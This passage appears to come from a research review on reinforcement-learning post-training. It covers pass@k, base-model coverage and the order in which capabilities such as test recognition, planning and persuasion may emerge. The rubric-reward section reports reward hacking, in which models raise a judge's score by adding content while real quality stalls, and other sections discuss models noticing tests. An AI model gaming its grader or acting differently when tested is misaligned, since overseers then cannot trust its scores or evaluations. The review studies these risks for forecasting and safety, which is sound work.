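Yin and colleagues tested how much the reward matters. They kept the training method and number of prompts fixed, and varied the source of the prompts and what scored the answers. The scorer was either a program that checked the final answer or a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences to score whole answers.

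| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training with an answer checker stalled at about half the chat score reached by training with a reward model on chat prompts. More checkable data did not help. General-Reasoner, another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions and had a chat score of 30.3.

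The bottom row, however, fits the selective view poorly. A model trained only on conversations, without an answer key, did as well at mathematics as one trained on mathematics. Training with the answer checker also raised the chat score from 4.3 to 29.9, though part of that rise probably reflects the base model learning to answer requests at all. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence that gains are unequal than that untrained abilities stay where they were.

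### Reasoning can't supply missing facts or a clearer picture

Everything a model writes while thinking comes from its parameters and the prompt. If neither contains a particular stranger's birthday, more thinking will not produce it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) turn this into a formal upper bound in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, and test 14 reasoning models on factual questions without web access. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Some models made more errors when they thought for longer, mostly because they attempted questions they had declined when thinking for less time. On one set of questions, such attempts accounted for 95% of the new errors from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

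Missing knowledge is less common than such results suggest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could complete a fact in its original Wikipedia context and whether they could answer ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not reliably recall 25% to 33%. Across models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons. The extra tokens allow more computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts helps the model recall the one it needs.

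These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, whereas Zhao and colleagues mainly compared long thinking with short. A little thinking recovers a good deal of stored knowledge, but additional thinking soon stops helping. Much of the apparent limit on models' knowledge of Wikipedia facts is therefore latent capability, which fits the view that models hold a large reserve of it. The limit is firmer for facts that pretraining text rarely or never contains, such as the private politics an agent must plan around at a particular company.

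Perception is also a firmer limit. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step reasoning on 12 kinds of image task. It improved performance on mathematical problems by 6.1% on average but worsened object counting by 4.8% and locating things in an image by 4.6%. As the reasoning went on, models rechecked their logic but referred back to the image less and less. When *Lost in Perception* (2026) gave models verified descriptions of the diagrams, they solved many of the physics and geometry problems they had previously failed. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, which may perceive images much better.

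Toner's talk suggests that gains could be selective even within persuasion. AI can already build a relationship with one person through text, but Toner expects a delay before it can manage a video call full of people with different interests and grievances. Better reasoning about arguments would do little to help it notice that someone on the call has stopped listening.

### Developers choose what to train

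A task can be easy to check and still lag because nobody trained models for it. Karpathy's revised explanation for jaggedness is "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" His example is chess, which improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He credits the large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to pretraining, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. He also complains that AI-written code is often bloated and brittle even when it works, and suspects that reinforcement learning includes no good reward for elegance. He thinks nothing fundamental prevents such a reward and that the labs just haven't added one.

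Some evidence helps separate the effect of developers' attention from that of verifiability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of four measures, all of which lean heavily on mathematics and programming. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, even though a computer can score that code as easily as any other. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. However, it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

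Mollick explains how laboratories' priorities shift using the term "reverse salient", which the historian Thomas Hughes used for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. When a weakness becomes the obvious obstacle to a product, laboratories concentrate on it, as they did with mathematics. A company that sells agents for customer service or sales would have a similar reason to work on persuasion.

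This mechanism can also release several capabilities at once. Mollick expects that when a bottleneck is removed, all the capabilities it held back will appear together. For example, if long-term planning and sustained persuasion both depended on better memory, fixing memory would release both, even though the developer had targeted a single weakness.

### Training can hide an ability

Post-training sometimes lowers scores. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with puzzles but often hurt coding. Training a base model on code made the format of its answers to other kinds of question so rigid that the grading program had trouble extracting them. Yin and colleagues, however, saw coding improve after mathematics training, so whether training in one domain helps or hurts another depends on the model and method.

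In their own example of harm, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to imitate 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, and its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, then dropped from 43.4% to 10.1%. A model that had only forgotten its science should still score about 25% by guessing, so the more likely explanation is that it often failed to give a usable answer.

Developers also suppress some behaviour on purpose, for example by training a chat assistant to present both sides of a political question. Preference training may also change how often a model mentions that it could be in a test. Elicitation could close a gap of this sort within a day, whereas a gap caused by missing knowledge would need new data or tools.

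### Rewards for tasks that are hard to check

The best reply to the selective view is that developers can create rewards for tasks that have no answer key. Karpathy himself largely concedes this. He thinks "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggests a council of AI judges for writing. Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which involved general techniques for improving models on tasks that are hard to verify.

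The most common new method uses a rubric. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, each with a weight, and a judge model decides which ones an answer meets. The reward is

(weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight.

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and a penalty of 2 for recommending needless antibiotics. An answer that names the cause, leaves out when to see a doctor and does not mention antibiotics scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

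By 2026 researchers had extended such rewards well beyond mathematics. *POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories, using a frontier model to score drafts on qualities such as predictability and cliché. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a small, fixed amount of specialists' time to build a reward for searching financial documents. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses people's written critiques to train better reward models, which then improve the models trained against them. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining answer checking with rubrics beat using either alone.

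These rewards are still weaker than an answer key. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and had three frontier models recheck the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the reward kept rising after real quality had levelled off. In the medical run, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

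Even the stronger judge did not solve the problem. When frontier models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the ones the model gave before training. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. The rubrics had mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the model included more of it.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the more optimistic result that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two results may be compatible, because random errors tend to average out over thousands of attempts, while a model can learn to exploit an error that its judge makes every time. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of judge made a meaningful difference to the trained model even when the rubric was kept fixed.

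This weakness raises a concern about persuasion, because a model rewarded for winning a judge's approval gets some practice at winning approval, whether or not its answers deserve it. Satisfying a checklist is very different from changing a voter's mind, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether one leads to the other. Still, the methods that extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work could unintentionally train models to persuade.

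### What the view predicts

The selective view predicts large gains in the domains that developers train models on and small ones elsewhere. Epoch AI holds a moderate version of this view. It expects the returns to reasoning to be "higher on easy-to-verify tasks", but also expects the benefits to spread.

The useful question is how unequal the gains are, since the strict version of this view, that there are no gains outside the trained domains, is wrong. Only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, although benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that models trained on games improved at algebra, which was not in their training.

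The view also predicts that a neglected capability will catch up suddenly when it gets a good reward, so a long gap does not guarantee a long warning. In the earlier hypothetical case of unequal gains, planning appeared at C = 1 and persuasion did not appear until C = 30. Suppose compute has reached 5 when better judges give persuasion a gain of 10 as well. Its requirement falls to 3, and it appears at once.

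On this view, the order in which capabilities appear should depend on developers' priorities. Two laboratories with similar base models but different training environments should see situational awareness, planning and persuasion appear at different times, and perhaps in a different order. If laboratories with very different priorities kept seeing the same order, something other than the choice of training would have to explain it.

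## The view that pretraining fixes the order

On this view, post-training can strengthen only what the base model already does occasionally, because reinforcement learning can reward only behaviour the model produces. If a base model sometimes recognises a test but almost never changes a sceptic's mind, there are many examples of the first behaviour to reward and hardly any of the second. Capabilities would therefore appear in order of how often the base model shows them, most frequent first.

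Language models do seem to learn tasks in a similar order during pretraining. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They ranked the tasks by when each model first passed a fixed accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first and multistep arithmetic came late. The agreement dropped substantially when they measured arrival relative to each model's own best score. They did not study post-training, so their results don't show whether the order carries over to it.

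### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a base model assigns to good answers. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure it by how many attempts a model needs on average to produce a best answer. If the model gives a best answer to a prompt with probability p, that number is 1/p, which they then average over prompts. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on one prompt and once in 10,000 attempts on another. Its average success rate is 25%, but the average number of attempts it needs is 5,001, nearly all of it due to the harder prompt.

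Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a "coverage profile", which compares the model π̂ with the distribution π that it is supposed to learn:

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N].

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer drawn from π. The formula gives the share of these answers that the model makes at least N times less likely than π does. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. If π produces good answers often enough, a low value is necessary and sufficient for this method to work. Pretraining loss is a less reliable guide because it is an average. In one of the paper's experiments, on a graph reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. Two base models under the same cap on loss could therefore have quite different sets of rare abilities.

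*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that a better algorithm can only partly make up for poor coverage, in a simplified model where training adjusts just the final layer. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need grading. But the algorithm must still generate about as many answers as the base model would need to produce a good one by chance, unless training keeps the model so close to the base that the search is easier anyway. The reduction in grading could matter for persuasion, where grading is the slow part.

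Qu (2026) builds on both papers in *Primitives and Paths*, arguing that researchers can't tell whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities until they know what the base model can do. They need to measure both how often it produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately.

### The arithmetic of rare successes

Imagine a base model that recognises a test once in 100 attempts, carries out a long plan once in 10,000 and changes a sceptic's mind once in 10 million. These rates are invented. The table shows how many successes to expect if a developer makes the same number of attempts at each behaviour and the rates don't change.

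| Behaviour | Base model's success rate | Successes in 100,000 attempts | Successes in 1 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a test | 1 in 10² | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Carrying out a long plan | 1 in 10⁴ | 10 | 100,000 |
| Changing a sceptic's mind | 1 in 10⁷ | 0.01 | 100 |

Suppose training splits the 100,000 attempts into 100 batches and updates the model after each. Test recognition succeeds about ten times in every batch, planning succeeds in about one batch in ten, and persuasion has a 1% chance of succeeding even once in the whole run. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a batch without a success. A success makes further successes more likely, so the model learns test recognition quickly, planning slowly, and almost certainly doesn't learn persuasion at all.

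Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how steeply the result of reinforcement learning can depend on a model's starting success rate. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that started at 3.52% reached 99.9%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 0.31% reached only 0.71%. When they first fine-tuned the smaller model until it produced the quotation 8% of the time, the same reinforcement learning took it to 92.5%, so size was not the main reason for the gap.

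In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a similar result for a simplified model. The number of graded attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/p when the base model has a reasonable chance of success, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the answer when the base model does no better than random guessing.

Even if pretraining fixes the order in which capabilities emerge, several can still be released at once. As a rough rule, a run of n attempts brings out behaviours with success rates above 1/n. A run 100 times larger would also bring out, all at once, any behaviours with rates between 1/(100n) and 1/n.

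### How the training recipe can change the order

Enlarging a run equally for every behaviour doesn't change the order. In the table, a billion attempts are enough to reach persuasion, but it still comes last. The order changes if the developer raises only persuasion to a billion attempts and leaves planning at 100,000, because persuasion then succeeds 100 times and planning ten times.

An easier curriculum takes far fewer attempts. Suppose that changing a sceptic's mind takes seven steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, which gives the overall rate of one in 10 million. The developer can start the model from conversations in which the first six steps have already gone well. The model then succeeds once in ten attempts, so 10,000 attempts give 1,000 successes. Once the last step is reliable, the developer starts one step earlier, and so on. The seven stages take 70,000 attempts, and planning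 would have succeeded about seven times in that many. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the developer knows what they are.

Rewarding each step separately has a similar effect. Each step would take about ten attempts to get right, or 70 for the whole conversation. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that checking the answer after every token makes the number of graded attempts grow in proportion to the answer's length instead of exponentially. Clay and colleagues tested partial credit on one competition problem that a model solved 3.9% of the time. Training that rewarded only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, whereas partial credit for intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. They had built the partial-credit reward around a known solution, which gave the model a lot of help.

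A few demonstrations can also be enough. Qu trained small models to perform two operations on strings of digits, then tested them on problems that combined the operations. One model performed each operation perfectly but solved none of the 150 combined problems in 64 attempts at each, and reinforcement learning didn't help. After training on 100 worked examples of combinations, it succeeded 6.4% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 45.2%. If demonstrations helped persuasion as much in the example above, persuasion would succeed 6,400 times in 100,000 attempts and overtake test recognition. But persuading people is a much messier task than rearranging digits, so demonstrations may not help as much.

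Even the choice of algorithm can matter. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model needs no more than six attempts on average to find the best answer, yet a standard algorithm makes that answer exponentially rare. The average reward still rises throughout, because the model shifts towards fairly good answers. Training discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, and resetting that reference model prevents the best answer from becoming rare.

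*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in real mathematics training. Learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less likely, and the problems that improved were mostly ones the base model already solved often. Ordinary training of this kind would keep the base model's order and widen the gaps in success rate. Focusing training on problems with low success rates counteracted the effect.

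### Three forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that behaviours the base model shows more often come out first, whatever the recipe. It would be refuted by two recipes that, applied to the same base model, reliably bring out the same two behaviours in opposite orders. This form is hard to believe, since a developer can train on the rarer behaviour and ignore the other. The claim is more defensible if it covers only recipes in which the model attempts each behaviour equally often and is rewarded only for complete success.

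*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026), the closest test of this view, compares 18 post-training runs on two small base models. Among competition problems that the base models rarely solved, runs on the same base model tended to improve on the same ones, even when different groups had used different algorithms. Duan estimates that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain, but the base model's own success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. Something about the base model seems to determine which problems improve, but it isn't mainly the model's initial success rate on them.

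Final accuracy is arguably a fairer measure than gain, because a capability arrives when it reaches a useful level, however much it had to improve. For one of the base models, Duan reports a correlation of 0.57 between initial success rate and final accuracy, where a perfect predictor would reach 0.96. The initial success rate therefore explains about a third of the predictable variation in final accuracy, which is far too little to fix the order in which capabilities arrive.

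The order may also differ between base models. The average gains on Duan's two models had a correlation of 0.25, far below the 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found during pretraining. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' tasks ranged from copying a word to multistep arithmetic, while Duan's competition problems are much closer in difficulty. It is unclear whether situational awareness, planning and persuasion differ that widely in difficulty. If they are similarly difficult, two laboratories could see different orders even with the same recipe.

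In a more moderate form of this view, post-training can change the order in which capabilities appear but can't bring out any beyond a limit set by the base model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes roughly this position, and adds that the limit depends on the base model, budget and training process. A behaviour would refute this view if the base model never showed it in any feasible number of attempts, but it became reliable after training that supplied no new information about it. Researchers disagree about whether this happens.

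The moderate form is hard to test fairly. If its defenders count every demonstration, curriculum and partial reward as new information, almost nothing could refute it, so they need to name the budget and the permitted help in advance. A finite sample can also miss a rare ability and so appear to refute the view. Another of Qu's models solved none of the combined test problems at first, then reached 48% after reinforcement learning. Qu later found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before the reinforcement learning began.

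The weak form of this view is that behaviours with higher success rates in the base model usually appear earlier, with many exceptions. It would be wrong if, across many behaviours and training recipes, base success rates bore no relation to the order in which behaviours appear. The evidence so far favours it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Versions with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) likewise uses pass@k with many attempts to predict which fine-tuned model will be best after reinforcement learning.

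Bansal and colleagues also found that adding mathematical text to pretraining increased the later gains from reinforcement learning, whereas making the model four times larger did not. So even if pretraining fixes the order in which capabilities appear, developers partly choose that order when they choose the pretraining data.

### What the base model can reveal in advance

If the order were fixed, developers could get early warning of dangerous capabilities by testing the base model. They would sample it many times, rank the behaviours by success rate and prepare for the most frequent first. A behaviour that appeared once in 10,000 attempts would be a reason to have safeguards ready before the next large training run.

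The most useful warnings concern the rarest behaviours, which are hard to measure. If a behaviour never appears in n attempts, a tester can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. Ten thousand attempts without the behaviour therefore can't rule out a rate below about 1 in 3,300, or distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000, which a large run could amplify, from 1 in 10 million. Base models are also hard to test. Bansal and colleagues had to put eight worked examples in the prompt to get answers to school mathematics problems, and it would be harder to set up a test in which a base model holds a ten-minute conversation with a sceptic.

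Qu proposes giving the base model the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. In the seven-step example, a few hundred attempts at each step would reveal a capability that might appear only once in ten million complete attempts. Testing each step in isolation is less reliable, because Qu's models could perform both operations and still fail to combine them.

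If the order depends on the post-training recipe instead, as the selective view predicts, testing the base model would suggest which capabilities post-training could release, but not which would appear first. This limit matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the original developer doesn't choose what later users train them to do.

A small trial of post-training may give a better warning. Duan found that the gains of one existing post-trained model predicted those of a new run on the same base model, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 for the two base models. Combining all the signals available before training gave correlations of 0.33 and 0.17. Those trials were about mathematics, so a developer worried about persuasion would have to include persuasion training in the trial.

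## Whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or builds them

If a base model limits what post-training can bring out, reinforcement learning should never produce a model that solves problems the base model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Researchers have tested this prediction many times since 2025, mostly with pass@k.

### What pass@k measures

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

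pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) measures reliability, while pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all when k is large. This makes pass@k useful for finding latent abilities and a rough measure of coverage.

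A benchmark score is an average over problems, so the ranking of two models can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves each on 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 5%. The base model overtakes it at 14 attempts, and at 256 the base model scores nearly 100% and the trained model 50%.

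In practice nobody knows p. Testers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random group of k of them contains at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

Lucky guesses can inflate the result. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random from that range would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

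### Base models catch up with enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in three sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), its mathematical version, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. They also tested models on coding problems and on mathematics problems with images.

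The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems and measured it along the way (scores in percent):

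| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, more training mostly improved results on the training problems, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than four points. The loss may not be inevitable. One of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, Reinforce++, finished about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems, though a difference that small could be noise.

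The trained models also solved nearly the same problems as their base models. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the chains of thought of DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every k. The limit therefore appears to apply to reinforcement learning, not to post-training in general.

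Later work found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But the same paper found that much longer training (another 2,000 steps) raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even under lenient grading, so the gain did not come only from formatting answers correctly.

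### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check whether lucky guesses could explain their result. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved, it had produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 out of 25 from GSM8K and five out of six from AIME, though the AIME sample is small. The coding results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass every test.

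Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ran this check on a large scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

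They also explain why rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Sound attempts score (1 − p)(α − β) above that average, and flawed ones score p(α − β) below it. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the average reward is 0.26, so sound attempts score 0.64 above average and flawed ones 0.16 below. The algorithm reinforces attempts that score above average, so sound reasoning becomes more common. If a shortcut from pretraining gives right answers more often than careful reasoning does, the algorithm reinforces the shortcut instead.

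The reply also has limits. On two easier benchmarks, the base model also soon found correct solutions, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. The judge can make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand. A chain of thought has to be complete to count, so the judge may have rejected some base-model solutions that were merely brief. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper extends the claim to coding, where lucky guesses matter much less.

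Average scores can also hide gains on some problems behind losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows only the problems that the base model failed in all of its initial attempts. During reinforcement learning, some of them became solvable within 256 attempts. A few might have done so without any training, since a model can fail 256 times on a problem it solves 1% of the time, and the paper includes an analysis of this noise. The noise doesn't affect the paper's main point that a falling average pass@256 doesn't rule out gains on some problems.

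### Building new skills out of old ones

Nobody outside the companies that train models like Qwen2.5 knows exactly what data they were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether any of their skills are new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to apply 25 functions that change a string of letters. One deletes repeated neighbouring letters, so "balloon" becomes "balon", and another adds the mirror image, so "balon" becomes "balonnolab". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model had to remember what each one did.

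Yuan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model on problems that apply one function to the output of another, rewarding only the correct final string. When tested on functions it had never practised combining, the model solved 64% of two-function problems and 27% of three-function problems, although it had trained on nothing longer than two. Reinforcement learning on single functions left the three-function score near zero, and fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems never raised that score above 2.6%.

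On these harder problems, extra attempts did not help the starting model catch up. For chains of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. On one- and two-function problems, the lead shrank with more attempts, as it did for Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues suspect that ordinary benchmarks contain too many problems that base models can already solve, so reinforcement learning puts little pressure on them to learn anything new.

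The model's mistakes on three-function problems changed too. Before, its most common mistake was ignoring the need to combine several functions. Afterwards it never made that mistake, and most of its remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

This may explain why models in *OMEGA* (2025) learned separate mathematical skills well through reinforcement learning but mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together. Their training had never rewarded combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) does reward it, by joining two mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs scored 69% on chains of three problems, against 40% for one trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning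 Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training only on the separate skills may not be enough for a model to combine them.

Other experiments found that reinforcement learning needs earlier training to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model trained on worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. A model trained on the same individual skills, but not on combinations of them, didn't improve at all. In the programming tasks of Ma and Anand's *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a handful of worked examples taught models to combine operations, provided the examples couldn't be solved by a shortcut. Reinforcement learning then preserved the skill without deepening it.

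The difference from Yuan and colleagues' result is probably smaller than it looks. Their model, Llama, already solved about 5% of three-function problems before reinforcement learning on combinations, so it could earn some reward from the start. It had also been trained on a good deal of code, in which functions often call one another, so it had already seen functions combined, though not these string functions.

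### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with only 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems, measuring difficulty by the number of operations needed. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used one of four ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20. An answer counted only if every step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

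On problems from the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model practised. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, practising on those with 11 to 14 consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. The base model could solve problems with 11 to 14 operations only occasionally, and Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence. Reinforcement learning therefore produces a real gain only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are hard for the model but still within reach.

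The base model also needs some exposure to the subject in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues wrote the same arithmetic into different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and varied how often one setting appeared in the pretraining data. When simple two-operation problems in that setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the skills transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

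The limit of what a model can solve moves as the model improves, so a problem that is too hard now may be useful for training later. Trainers can also move this limit deliberately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses large numbers of attempts to find problems near a model's limit, gives a little guidance on a few of them until some attempts succeed, and then applies reinforcement learning. This method raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

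### Reinforcement learning in the middle of pretraining

Bansal and colleagues studied this question by applying reinforcement learning to partly pretrained models. Their main model had 1 billion parameters and a full pretraining run of 50 billion tokens. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, though some of these very early runs failed for no obvious reason. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual sequence of fine-tuning on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning.

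Reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly to the base model. In the usual sequence, fine-tuning raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that this drop is largely a side effect of the earlier fine-tuning. The model has already seen solutions to the same questions, so it has less left to discover during reinforcement learning.

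That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still saw the curves cross. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to show a crossing, since many of the crossings came later. Differences between the base models may also explain the results. Qwen2.5 went through far more pretraining, which may have included many worked solutions, so it may have behaved more like Bansal and colleagues' fine-tuned model than their base model.

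Widening and narrowing can also happen in the same run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model. They describe an early discovery phase, in which the range of problems the model could solve grew, followed by a long phase of sharpening within that range. If this is typical, a study that measures only the final model could miss the discovery phase.

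### Three situations a base model can be in

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu argues that these studies disagree mainly because they start from models in different situations, and proposes two measurements to distinguish those situations. Full-solution support is how often the base model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. Primitive coverage is the model's success rate on its weakest step, when the tester supplies everything that comes before each step and says what to do next. A model that correctly copies a database 95% of the time, checks the copy 90% of the time and repairs errors 20% of the time has a primitive coverage of 20%.

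The two measurements define three regimes:

- In amplification, both are high. Reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent, so pass@1 rises much more than pass@k. The results of Yue and colleagues belong here.
- A composition-limited model can do the steps but rarely puts them together. Reinforcement learning can raise both pass@1 and pass@k if the model succeeds now and then, and otherwise it needs worked examples or an easier curriculum.
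- An acquisition-limited model lacks some of the steps, and probably needs more training data before reinforcement learning can help.

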